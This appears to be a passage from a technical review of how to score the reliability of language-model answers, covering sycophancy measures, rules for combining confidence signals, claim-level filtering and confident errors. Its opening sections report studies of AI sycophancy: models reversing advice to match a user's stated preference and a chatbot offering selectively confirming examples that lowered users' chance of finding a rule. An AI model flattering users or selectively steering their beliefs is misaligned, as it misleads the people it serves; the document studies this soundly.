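The tiny constant $\tau$ prevents division by zero. If a model answers yes to 80% of questions when nudged toward yes and to 40% when nudged away, $S$ is 0.30. Computing $S$ requires no correct answers and no judge. On moral disputes from Reddit, $S$ averaged 0.52 for Mistral Large 3 and 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

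Confident wording generally had more effect than tentative wording, and commands had the most consistent effect. When Llama 4 Scout judged which of two responses was better, $S$ rose from 0.28 for low-certainty commands to 1.83 for high-certainty ones, while the same suggestion phrased as a question had almost no effect. On debate questions, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to contradict confident users. SyRoUP's categories cover users' stated certainty but not the grammatical form of their suggestions. These results suggest that a recalibration should include both.

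### Flattery and validation

All these designs assume that an answer can be marked right or wrong. That is often impossible with social sycophancy, which *Are You Sure You're Sure?* describes as excessive preservation of the user's self-image. If a user asks whether they were right to skip a friend's wedding and the model reassures them, a developer has no correct-or-incorrect label to add to the graded set, and the same is true of praise. The developer could use the majority verdict of Reddit readers as the reference, but the score would then estimate the chance that those readers agree with the model.

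The user's influence is still measurable in such cases. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) takes everyday advice topics on which a model consistently leans one way, has the user state the opposite preference without giving a reason, and records whether the model reverses its stance. A reversal shows that the preference changed the advice, but not that the new advice is worse, and a reversal rate of 30% doesn't correspond to any particular chance of error. A system could report the reversal rate next to the probability of correctness, but adding the two would produce a number with no clear meaning.

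Sycophancy can mislead people even when every statement is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule with the help of a chatbot. The chatbot gave valid examples, but they tended to fit what the user already believed. Confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds among people who used a GPT model with its default behaviour, and the selective examples made them less likely to find the rule. Each example would have deserved a high probability of being correct. The harm came from the examples the chatbot left out, which a score attached to one output at a time cannot account for.

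## Combining signals and claims into one number

The Berkeley proposal calls for a single score, but a developer who has chosen some signals, and perhaps a correction for the user's opinion, still has several numbers. To get one number, the developer puts the signals on a common scale, chooses a rule to combine them, tunes the rule on a graded set, and recalibrates the result. The choice of rule causes most of the trouble, because rules that all sound sensible can give nearly opposite results for the same answer.

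### Four rules applied to one answer

Signals start out in different units. Agreement is a share between 0 and 1, entropy is in nats, and a log-probability is a negative number with no lower limit. To make signals comparable, *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) clips extreme values and then rescales each signal by the range it takes in a dataset. The confidence of an answer then depends on the other answers in the dataset. A raw uncertainty of 1 becomes a confidence of 0.75 if the values run from 0 to 4, but 0.5 if they run from 0 to 2. Calibrating each signal separately on graded answers before combining them is cleaner, because 0.9 then means the same thing for every signal.

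Suppose a model answers a question about a supplied document. Token probability gives the answer a confidence of 0.90, agreement among repeated answers gives 0.95, and a check against the document gives 0.20.

| Rule | Combined confidence |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.68 |
| Minimum | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.17 |
| Sum of log-odds, from even prior odds | 0.98 |

The last rule comes from Bayes' theorem. If the signals are independent pieces of evidence, their odds multiply. Here the odds are 9, 19 and 0.25, which multiply to 42.75, or a confidence of 0.98. For $K$ signals with confidences $c_k$, the general formula is

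$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln\frac{c_k}{1-c_k} - (K-1)\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of answers that are correct before anyone looks at a signal. With even prior odds the last term is zero. But if the model usually gets 80% of such questions right, each of the three confidences already includes that fact, and a plain sum counts it three times. Subtracting it twice brings the result down from 0.98 to 0.73.

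The independence assumption introduces more error than the prior. It holds only if wrong answers with high token probability are no more likely than other wrong answers to have high agreement. But both signals come from the same model, and a model that has learned a falsehood tends to write it with high probability and to repeat it. If agreement adds no information beyond token probability, the two together should count as roughly one signal. Giving each half weight lowers the result from 0.98 to 0.77, again starting from even odds. Evidence from outside the model overlaps less. MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* describes a method that compares a model's answers with those of other models, and the researchers found that using models from different companies was the simplest way to get a good comparison group.

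Multiplying the signals would give the chance that several independent claims are all true, but the signals all concern whether the same answer is correct. Three signals of 0.9 give a product of 0.73, so extra evidence in favor of an answer lowers its score. Taking the minimum lets a single low signal set the score. That is reasonable when the signal's source is trustworthy, but with ten noisy signals, one will nearly always be low.

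The mean is the most popular rule, but it allows good signals to offset a bad one. A confidence of 0.68 looks like mild doubt, but here the document apparently doesn't support the answer. Adding signals can make this worse. If the developer computes two more measures of agreement and both are 0.95, the mean rises to 0.79, even though they add no information about the document.

### Tuning the weights

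A graded set can settle how much each signal should count. Logistic regression, the usual method, extends Platt scaling from one signal to several:

$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c} = b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k z_k$$

Here $z_k$ is the log-odds of signal $k$, and the developer chooses the constant $b$ and the weights $w_k$ that make the marks in the graded set most probable. If two signals overlap, the fit divides the weight between them. If low document support nearly always goes with an error, the source check gets a large weight. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 1.5 and a constant of zero, the answer in the example gets a confidence of 0.49. The source check's fitted weight will be small in another setting if a source score of 0.20 mostly reflects true details that the document doesn't mention, like the chief executive's age.

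Logistic regression produces a probability directly, so it also does much of the recalibration. A weighted average needs a separate step. If only 45% of graded answers with an average near 0.68 are correct, the developer needs a rule that converts 0.68 to 0.45. However, recalibration cannot distinguish between answers with the same average. An answer with signals of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.20 has almost the same mean as one with three signals of 0.68, so any rule applied to the mean will treat the two alike, even if the first kind of answer is wrong far more often.

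### Weighted averages and trained combinations

BSDetector, which Chen and Mueller introduced in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (2023), is an early composite that works with any chat interface. It averages two signals:

$$C = \beta O + (1-\beta) S$$

$O$ is the agreement between the answer and other sampled answers, based partly on exact matches and partly on an entailment model's estimate of whether they contradict each other. $S$ is the model's self-assessment of its answer, scored 1, 0.5 or 0. With $\beta$ at 0.7 and agreement of 0.95, the composite is 0.97 if the model rates its answer correct ($S = 1$) and 0.67 if it rates it incorrect ($S = 0$). The same procedure can choose among candidate answers. It scores each against the samples already drawn, so only the self-assessments need new calls to the model.

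Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) object in *CoCoA* that this design relies on the model's ability to assess itself in words and that someone has to pick $\beta$. Both objections are fair, because when a model approves nearly every answer, the composite ranks answers no better than agreement alone does.

Bouchard and Chauhan of CVS Health replaced the single coefficient with a set of tuned weights. Their ensemble, part of the open-source toolkit UQLM, is a weighted average of any confidence scores the developer supplies, such as agreement, token probability and verdicts from judge models. The weights cannot be negative, so tuning can remove a signal from the composite but not reverse its effect. A search program tries many sets of weights and keeps the one with the best AUROC or F1 on graded answers.

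F1 depends on a threshold. If precision $P$ is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of correct answers that the system accepts, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The test covered four models, the newest being GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on six sets of 1,000 questions each. Tuning used four fifths of the answers and testing used the remaining fifth, rotating so that each fifth served once as the test set. The ensemble had the best AUROC in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and question set, and the best F1 in 16.

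On AUROC, the combined score lost to token probability three times, to a measure of agreement twice and to GPT-4o as a judge once. The strongest reason to combine signals is that the best single signal varied. Some form of agreement was best in 11 of the 24 combinations, a judge model in 8 and token probability in 5.

The F1 result deserves less weight. Four of the 16 F1 wins came on a set of science questions, where the ensemble's recall was 1.00 and its precision was between 0.94 and 0.99. If a model is right 95% of the time, accepting all its answers already gives an F1 of 0.97, so the ensemble's score may have contributed little on those questions.

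Agreement signals failed for Gemini 1.5 Flash on two of the multiple-choice sets because the model gave practically the same answer every time. Its answers matched each other exactly at a rate of 0.99 on one set and 1.00 on the other, so filtering by agreement did not improve accuracy. The ensemble was still the best score on the first set, but token probability alone did better on the second.

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) tested whether such gains hold in less favorable conditions. It compared the weighted average with logistic regression and two methods built from decision trees, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on mathematics, factual questions, reading comprehension, computer code and long answers. The best combination had a higher AUROC than the best single signal in 30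 of 32 settings, tied it in one, and was 0.01 lower in the other.

The gain varied considerably. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.882 on one set of mathematics questions and from 0.832 to 0.898 on another. On computer code, it rose by only 0.01 to 0.02 for each model. Chauhan and colleagues point out that their comparison favors the single signal, because they picked the best one using the test answers, which no developer could do in advance. However, the comparison also favors the combination, because they counted the best of four rules in each setting.

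On the second of those mathematics sets, the plain weighted average leveled off at an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.86, no better than the best single signal, while random forests reached 0.90 for both Gemini models. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to the signals. It can learn, for example, to disregard high agreement when another signal is low, which no fixed set of weights can do. This flexibility requires more data. The tree methods needed 300 to 500 graded answers to level off, while logistic regression usually needed 200 to 300. Gradient boosting, the other tree method, sometimes got worse with more data on long answers. Chauhan and colleagues recommend logistic regression as the best all-round choice.

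Variety among the signals mattered more than their number. A combination of signals computed from text alone beat the best such signal in 19 of 20 settings. A combination of six measures of token probability beat the best of the six in only 11, presumably because all six are calculated from the same few numbers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on one set of factual questions, the text-only combination scored 0.857 and the full combination 0.822. This result is weaker evidence against adding signals because the two combinations were evidently tested on different answers. The best text-only signal scored higher than the best signal overall, which is impossible on identical test data.

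The best combination also had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than any individual signal in 29 of 32 settings, and its ECE never exceeded 0.06. When Chauhan and colleagues fitted a combination to one dataset and applied it to another of the same kind, it beat the best individual signal in 23 of 28 cases and lost at most 0.03 in AUROC. But AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so these results don't show whether the combination stayed calibrated on the new dataset. Althoubi's six-signal score kept its ranking ability across model families but lost its calibration, so developers should expect to recalibrate. Chauhan and colleagues did not test transfer between subjects, such as from mathematics to factual questions, or between models.

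### Products

Without graded answers a developer has to fix the rule in advance, and some recent composites multiply uncertainties instead of averaging confidences. CoCoA, by Vashurin and colleagues, is one of them:

$$U = u(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(1 - s(y, y_i)\big)$$

Here $u$ is the uncertainty of answer $y$, computed from its token probabilities, the $y_i$ are $M$ other sampled answers, and $s$ is the similarity in meaning between $y$ and each $y_i$, from 0 to 1. The formula comes from minimum Bayes risk, a method first used in machine translation, which selects the answer with the lowest expected loss when the other samples are treated as correct. CoCoA defines that loss as dissimilarity multiplied by token uncertainty.

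The researchers tested it on the base versions of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, before any training as assistants. They measured the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how fast the average quality of the remaining answers improves as a system rejects the most uncertain ones first. It is 0 for a random order and 1 for an ideal one. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, using the best version of CoCoA for each task, were:

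| Task | Best token-probability signal | Agreement | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.409 | 0.437 | 0.454 |
| Translation | 0.399 | 0.421 | 0.519 |
| Summarization | 0.369 | 0.024 | 0.387 |

The gain is large for translation and small for the other two tasks. In summarization, agreement was almost useless as a signal, but multiplying by it did not worsen the results. Another version trains a small network to predict the disagreement from the model's activations, so it needs no sampling when the system is in use. It performed nearly as well, scoring 0.449 on question answering against 0.451 for the sampling version when both used the probability of the whole answer.

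Unlike a product of confidences, a product of uncertainties is high only if both signals indicate doubt, so one low uncertainty is enough to cancel a high one. This is often appropriate, because an answer that the model could phrase in twenty ways will have a low probability, and perfect agreement in meaning shows that the phrasing is the cause. But if every sample repeats the same error, disagreement is zero and so is the composite, however high the token uncertainty. In the example with the document, token uncertainty is 0.10 and disagreement is 0.05, so their product is 0.005. Multiplying by the source check's uncertainty of 0.80 would lower it to 0.004, even though the source check is the only signal that indicates an error.

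CoCoA lost its advantage in a test by Chauhan and colleagues, where it was never the best of the signals they compared on Gemini and GPT models. They conclude that trained combinations are consistently better than fixed ones.

Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, multiply token uncertainty by a measure taken from inside the model. Their Global-Local Uncertainty score, or GLU, needs only one answer and no graded set. The global part follows the model's activations from token to token. If they keep moving along a few directions, the researchers take this as a sign that the model is retrieving something it knows. If they scatter over many, it may be piecing together something plausible. With $\lambda_i$ as the share of the activations' spread that lies along direction $i$, the measure is

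$$S = -\ln \sum_i \lambda_i^2$$

It is 0 if a single direction accounts for everything, and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for two equal directions. The method adjusts $S$ for the length of the answer and averages it over the layers, which gives a number $\tilde{S}$ between 0 and 1. The local part $R$ averages the uncertainty of the most doubtful tokens. Taking $R$ as positive, the score is

$$\mathrm{GLU} = (1 + \tilde{S})\,R$$

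Medina and colleagues compared GLU with a purely local method and a purely global one, using three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and six datasets. GLU had the highest AUROC in 13 of 18 settings, though two of those were ties to three decimal places. On trivia questions with Gemma 3 12B, it reached 0.817, against 0.597 for the local method and 0.700 for the global one. Its average gain over the best simple alternative was much smaller. Over all 18 settings, GLU averaged 0.676, against 0.655 for the mean log-probability of the answer, which takes very little computation.

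GLU lost mainly where the tokens carried little information. On Arabic questions, the local method was close to chance, and GLU trailed the global method by about 0.05 with two of the three models. On long answers, GLU's AUROC was 0.654 with one model, 0.496 with another and 0.358 with the third. The last two results count among its 13 wins only because the alternatives scored even lower.

GLU is meant to catch wrong answers even when the model appears confident in every token, but its formula limits how well it can do so. The multiplier is never more than 2, so an answer with a local uncertainty of 0.05 can score at most 0.10. It will always rank as safer than an answer with a local uncertainty of 0.15, however scattered its activations are.

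Both papers report that adding the signals worked worse than multiplying them. For GLU the difference was large, with an average AUROC of 0.621 for the sum. But the comparison may be unfair to addition. Medina and colleagues give the local part a negative sign, so it falls as uncertainty rises, while the global part rises. This doesn't affect the product, but in the sum as they write it, the two signals work against each other. Vashurin and colleagues' sum has a milder problem. When $u$ is a negative log-probability it has no upper limit, while disagreement never exceeds 1, so $u$ can outweigh disagreement. A product avoids this because multiplying one factor by ten leaves the order of the answers unchanged. This makes the product practical when the signals aren't on a common scale, but it doesn't show that uncertainties naturally multiply.

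### Multiple testing

A fourth kind of composite lets any signal raise an alarm but demands stronger evidence from a signal that stands alone. Li and colleagues first convert each signal into a conformal p-value by comparing the new case with $n$ cases that the model answered correctly:

$$q = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{correct cases at least as uncertain as the new one}\}}{1 + n}$$

A $q$ of 0.02 means the new case looks more uncertain than about 98% of correct ones. Converting each signal to a rank also puts the signals on the same scale.

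With four signals, taking the smallest p-value and flagging anything below 0.10 would raise far too many false alarms, because each signal gets its own chance to be unlucky. The method therefore sorts the $K$ p-values and flags the case if, for any $j$, the $j$-th smallest is at or below

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} 1/i}\cdot\frac{j}{K}$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerated rate of false alarms. (The full version includes a small extra margin for the limited number of correct cases.) For four signals and a rate of 10%, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. A case with p-values of 0.020, 0.022, 0.30 and 0.60 gets a flag, because the second smallest is under 0.024. A case with 0.015, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 does not. The sum in the denominator makes the limits strict enough to hold even when the signals are correlated, which is just the condition that the log-odds rule could not handle.

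Li and colleagues combined semantic entropy, a variant of it and two other measures of agreement, and tested the combination with four open models on two question sets. It had the best AUROC in six of the eight cases, but by small margins, such as 0.914 against 0.899 for Llama 2 13B on questions about a conversation. At a fixed false-alarm rate of 10%, it detected the most hallucinations in only three of the eight. With Mistral 7B, it never had the best AUROC or detection rate. Its main advantage was that it avoided very poor results. One agreement measure, based on shared words, was the best in two cases but detected only 30% of hallucinations in another, where the combination detected 86%.

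Three details of the test weaken the case for using the method to score single answers. The method rates a question, not an individual answer to it. A question counted as free of hallucination only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers overlapped sufficiently with the reference, so a question that the model answered correctly half the time went into the hallucination group. That definition favors signals that measure agreement. For the detection results, the researchers adjusted the limits until the false-alarm rate was 10% instead of using those from the formula, so the reported performance is not that of the version with the guarantee. The guarantee covers only false alarms on correct cases, not the share of hallucinations that go undetected.

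### Long answers

Many answers contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, so a single probability of being correct describes them poorly. Most methods for long text therefore split the answer into claims, score each claim and combine the scores.

Each claim split from the output has to make sense alone. A fact-checker can't verify "She won it again eight years later" until someone replaces the pronouns with the person and the prize. A language model usually does this work, and the number of claims depends on how finely it divides the text. "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in physics in 1903 and in chemistry in 1911" could count as one claim or as four.

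Suppose a split gives 20 claims, each with a calibrated confidence of 0.95. If they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

The product is the right rule here because the claims are distinct and must all be true. The mean is still 0.95, but it estimates the share of claims that are true, so we should expect one false claim among the 20.

The 36% depends heavily on independence. For claims with confidences $c_i$, the chance that all $m$ are true can lie anywhere within

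$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{m}(1-c_i)\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all true}) \;\le\; \min_i c_i$$

If each of 20 claims has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true can be anywhere from 0 to 95%, depending on how the claims are related. It is 95% if the claims are either all true or all false, as they might be in a biography of the wrong person. Treating the claims as independent gives 36%. Snowballing, in which a model defends an early mistake with further ones, concentrates errors in fewer answers and so makes the true figure higher than 36%. A developer who wants the chance that a whole answer is free of error therefore has to recalibrate on whole graded answers, even if the individual claims are well calibrated. The expected number of false claims is 1 whether or not the claims are related.

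Averages hide bad claims just as they hide bad signals. An answer about a medicine with 19 background claims at 0.99 and a dose at 0.40 has a mean of 0.96, slightly higher than that of the answer with 20 claims at 0.95. The minimum, 0.40, exposes the low-scoring dose. Padding also distorts both the mean and the product. Adding 20 safe claims at 0.99 to the 20 at 0.95 raises the mean to 0.97 but lowers the product to 0.29, although the original claims are as reliable as before.

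Scoring individual claims is harder than scoring short answers. Chauhan and colleagues had models write about large rivers and edible mushrooms, which produced about 32 claims per answer, and graded each claim against Wikipedia. Their signals included the model's own judgement and several measures from a network that links each claim to the sampled answers that support it. Claims supported by most of the samples are central in this network. Combining the signals beat the best single one in all eight settings. Even so, the best combination for the rivers reached an AUROC of only 0.713 with GPT-4o and 0.686 with GPT-4o-mini, about the same as Kang and colleagues' best signals on biographies. The river and mushroom questions both test recall of facts using one fixed form of question, so results could differ for documents that argue or summarize.

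A system can use such scores to delete doubtful claims and show the rest. Conformal filtering sets the deletion threshold so that the remaining claims are all true with a chosen probability. For example, a developer takes 99 graded answers and records the highest confidence score of any false claim in each, or zero if there is none. For a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th-lowest of these values, and the system deletes every claim scored at or below it. By the same ranking argument as for whole answers, a new, similar answer then has at most a 10% chance of retaining a false claim.

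The argument holds even if claims are not independent, because it treats each answer as one unit. The number of true claims lost to filtering depends on how well the scores rank claims. Consider an answer with 30 true claims and two false ones, and assume that the scores of both kinds follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.7, a threshold high enough to reliably remove the false claims keeps only about six of the 30 true ones. With an AUROC of 0.9, it keeps about 17. At the accuracy that Chauhan and colleagues measured, a filter that reliably removes falsehoods would therefore remove most of the answer too. Deleting a true claim can also mislead readers if the claim was a warning attached to a piece of advice.

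### One number or several

The best argument for a single number is that any decision to show, withhold or check an answer combines the signals anyway. If a system reports 0.90, 0.95 and 0.20 side by side, somebody has to weigh them, and a rule fitted to graded answers will probably do it better than a hurried reviewer. Chauhan and colleagues observe that fitting such a rule takes little extra effort, because the graded answers a developer needs to find the best single signal are enough to train a combination. A regulator comparing systems also needs a quantity that means the same thing in each, such as a calibrated chance of error rather than a table of entropies and similarity scores.

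The argument for reporting the separate signals is that different causes of doubt call for different responses. Low support from a document is a reason to read the document. Widely varying answers may mean that the question was ambiguous, in which case the remedy is to ask the user what they meant. A composite of 0.5 could result from either problem. Separate signals also make failures in the score easier to spot. If the source check stops finding documents and returns 0.5 for everything, the composite still looks plausible, but anyone looking at the source check alone would quickly notice the constant value.

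These arguments mostly apply to different users. Software that decides whether to release an answer needs one calibrated number, while developers and auditors need the separate scores, and storing both takes almost no extra resources. There is more reason to show the separate scores for long answers, because readers can use a score for each claim to find which sentences to check, which they can't do with an overall 36% chance that everything is true.

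## Errors the model makes with confidence

Using uncertainty to measure misinformation risk assumes that language models hallucinate when they lack knowledge, and that this lack shows up as uncertainty, either in low word probabilities or in answers that change from one sample to the next. If both assumptions hold, an answer with low uncertainty carries little risk.

Uncertainty signals track errors often enough to be useful, but they assign low uncertainty to some wrong outputs. These confident errors matter more when the model is wrong more often. Suppose 70% of a model's correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones have low uncertainty. If the model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, 560 correct answers and 40 wrong ones have low uncertainty, so about 7% of the low-uncertainty answers are wrong. If it gets only 400 right, the counts are 280 and 120, and 30% are wrong. Recalibration would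 set the confidence for low-uncertainty answers to 0.93 in the first case and 0.70 in the second, but it would not identify which answers are wrong.

### Where the inference fails

When a falsehood is common in the training data, a model can learn it as the answer and show little uncertainty about it. For example, a model that has learned the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon gives that answer a high probability, repeats it in every sample and rates it as true when prompted to check it. This is why token probability and P(True) did little better than guessing on TruthfulQA, although probes of the model's activations did somewhat better.

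Semantic entropy, the best-known uncertainty signal, was poor at detecting errors on questions about things that don't exist, even though these errors should be the easiest to detect because the model has no information about the subject. Agnimo and colleagues gave three models 2,000 questions about invented things and counted an answer as an error if it failed to reject the premise. The models accepted the premise 83% to 96% of the time. Semantic entropy detected these errors with an average AUROC of only 0.58. The best of the 46 estimators (ways of computing uncertainty) reached 0.73, and counting the tokens in the answer reached 0.70.

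A model may also accept a false premise about something real. If a user asks why the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the model may offer an explanation, even if it would have denied the claim when asked directly. The error then has more to do with the user's suggestion than with ignorance, and a test with invented names doesn't measure it.

A model can be confidently wrong about a fact that has changed since its training data ended. If the data ended before a new president took office, the model will name the previous one with high probability, in every sample, and will confirm the name when asked to check it. This is inferred from how the signals work, not measured, but it is hard to see what in the model's output could reveal an event that happened after its training. A developer could instead lower the confidence score according to the time since training ended. If the holder of some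 office changes with a probability of 10% a year, an answer that deserved a confidence of 0.95 at the end of training deserves about 0.95 × 0.9² = 0.77 two years later. This correction requires an estimate of how fast each kind of fact changes, which no signal computed from the answer provides.

In all these cases the model lacks the right answer or accepts a bad question. The inference also fails when the model has the right answer but gives a wrong one.

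### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

To find confident errors, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, asked a model each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5, and kept the questions it answered correctly every time. They then put a short text before each question. One version imitated a child who needs help with a school project, and another told a story, with deliberate spelling mistakes, about two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test. When the model then gave a wrong answer, they measured its certainty using the probability of the answer's first token, the difference in probability between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy.

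In models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, between 10% and 40% of errors were made with certainty above the threshold that best separated correct answers from wrong ones. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion version, or slightly more so.

Any imperfect signal leaves some errors on the wrong side of any threshold, so these percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. The better evidence is that the same confident errors recurred more often than chance would explain. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, with token probability as the measure, the confident errors under the two introductions overlapped by 27%, while equally large random samples of its errors overlapped by less than 4%.

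In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested 56 everyday prompts, which human annotators rated as neutral, to address the objection that few people write to a chatbot about Alice and Bob. They also tested instructions to be truthful. In one example, Mistral 7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific when the prompt asked for precise, factual replies.

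Models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 14% of the questions they had previously answered correctly six times out of six, depending on the model, the questions and the style of prompt. With everyday prompts, 9% to 43% of these errors were made with high certainty. For Mistral 7B on real search queries, everyday prompts led to errors on 9.2% of the known questions, and about 40% of those errors had a high token probability, so roughly one known question in 28 produced a confident error. Such errors are uncommon, but a score built to catch errors would miss nearly all of them.

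Six correct answers might not be evidence of knowledge, so the researchers tested this with steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to the model's activations while it answers. They calculated the adjustment from the difference between activations for correct and wrong answers. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should correct an error only if the model already has the right answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. This gap supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, although steering left most errors on known questions uncorrected.

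Rephrasing the question works least well as a remedy for confident errors, even though the model can answer the question correctly. On search queries, Mistral's errors with high token probability overlapped by 41% between everyday prompt styles, compared with 14% for random samples of its errors. Methods that withhold an answer when certainty is low performed well on errors in general but poorly on confident ones, whereas a probe of the model's activations lost little accuracy. The probe worked best when confident errors made up 65% of its training examples, and this version beat the general-purpose methods by 1% to 5%.

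By design, both studies excluded questions that the model always answers wrongly. Their percentages therefore leave out popular falsehoods and outdated facts, and can't be used to estimate how common confident errors are overall.

### Forty-six estimators on four tasks

A single signal might fail on these errors while another succeeds, so the comparison by Agnimo and colleagues is useful mainly because it tests many estimators. These include token probabilities, agreement, self-judgement, attention, distance from training activations, and hybrids such as CoCoA. The human labels in RAGTruth applied only to the original answers, so the researchers ran those answers back through the models to recover the token probabilities. A language model graded the other three tasks.

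The table gives the AUROC of eight estimators and of answer length, averaged over the three models.

| Estimator | Unsupported by document | Short facts | Long factual answers | Nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Average token probability | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
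| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Contradictions among samples | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| CoCoA, with whole-answer probability | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Attention score | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

At each step, claim-conditioned probability counts only the alternative tokens that would have changed the meaning. It and CoCoA were the two steadiest estimators, but it never scored above 0.73. Several entries are below 0.5, which means that wrong answers tended to look more certain than right ones. Contradiction among samples was one of the best signals for long factual answers but was worse than guessing for answers based on a document.

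Part of that failure may come from the setup. The agreement-based signals used ten new samples, which did not include the answer that people had marked. New samples can agree with each other about a document while the marked answer contains an invented detail. The RAGTruth answers also averaged nearly 200 tokens, and two summaries of that length rarely say exactly the same thing, even when both are faithful. But a composite score has to rate the answer the user sees, so these signals would have the same weakness in practice.

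Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When the model was held fixed, estimator rankings on different tasks had an average tau between 0.09 and 0.13. A tau of 0.1 means that an estimator that beats another on one task has about a 55% chance of beating it on a different task, so a developer who picks estimators using one kind of question learns almost nothing about which will work on another. When the task was held fixed and the model changed, tau was 0.71 for long factual answers and 0.66 for short facts, but only 0.34 for document-based answers and 0.30 for nonexistent things.

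For Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth, answer length detected hallucinations better than any uncertainty estimator, with an AUROC of 0.75, followed by the attention score at 0.69. Longer answers have more room for an unsupported statement, and the share with at least one rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest. Among answers of similar length, length was only slightly better than chance, with an average AUROC between 0.54 and 0.57. Whole-answer probability and claim-conditioned probability still scored between 0.64 and 0.75 within every fifth of Mistral's answers when grouped by length, but on both Llama models they fell to about chance or below.

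The three models were small and date from 2023. Excluding refusals, they got 86% to 93% of the short factual questions wrong. At that rate, even an answer with low uncertainty would probably be wrong, which is not the case for current models. Many of the 46 estimators also need token probabilities or activations, so outsiders could not run the whole comparison on a closed model. The nearest evidence on current models comes from Hayes and colleagues, whose tests found stated confidence not much better than guessing. Those tests cover only one of the weaker signals and don't rank the others, but they don't suggest that stated confidence has become reliable in better models. The finding that the ranking of signals changes from task to task has not yet been tested on current models.

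### Comparison with other models

The main reply to the problem of confident errors is to stop relying on one model. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, another model may give a different one. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, built a score called Total Uncertainty on this idea. Let $s_{\text{self}}$ be the average similarity in meaning between two answers from the model under test, and $s_{\text{cross}}$ the average similarity between its answers and those of a group of comparison models. The score adds the model's own inconsistency to the extra disagreement between models:

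$$U_{\text{total}} = (1 - s_{\text{self}}) + (s_{\text{self}} - s_{\text{cross}}) = 1 - s_{\text{cross}}$$

The two parts are called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, although a model can also be inconsistent because it lacks knowledge. $s_{\text{self}}$ cancels in the sum, so Total Uncertainty is how much the model's answers differ, on average, from other models' answers.

Suppose similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, and the model always answers A. If two of four comparison models always answer A and the other two answer B and C, then $s_{\text{self}}$ is 1, $s_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 0.5. Self-consistency alone would give an uncertainty of 0. Now suppose the model answers A 70% of the time and B 30%, while every comparison model answers A. The model's own inconsistency is 0.42, and the extra disagreement, which represents epistemic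 uncertainty, is 0.58 − 0.70 = −0.12. A negative amount of epistemic uncertainty has no obvious meaning, but the total of 0.30 is sensible because 30% of the model's answers differ from the consensus. The formula gives 0.30 whether the output shown is A or B. A score for each output would have to compare the answer shown with the other models' answers.

The test used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on ten tasks ranging from trivia to translation and summarization. For a fair comparison, both methods used ten answers, with Total Uncertainty taking two from each of the five models and self-consistency taking all ten from one. Across all models and tasks, Total Uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.746 and self-consistency 0.707. In the 5% of cases where the model was most consistent, the comparison models disagreed with it significantly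 more when it was wrong than when it was right. The method relies on this difference to detect confident errors.

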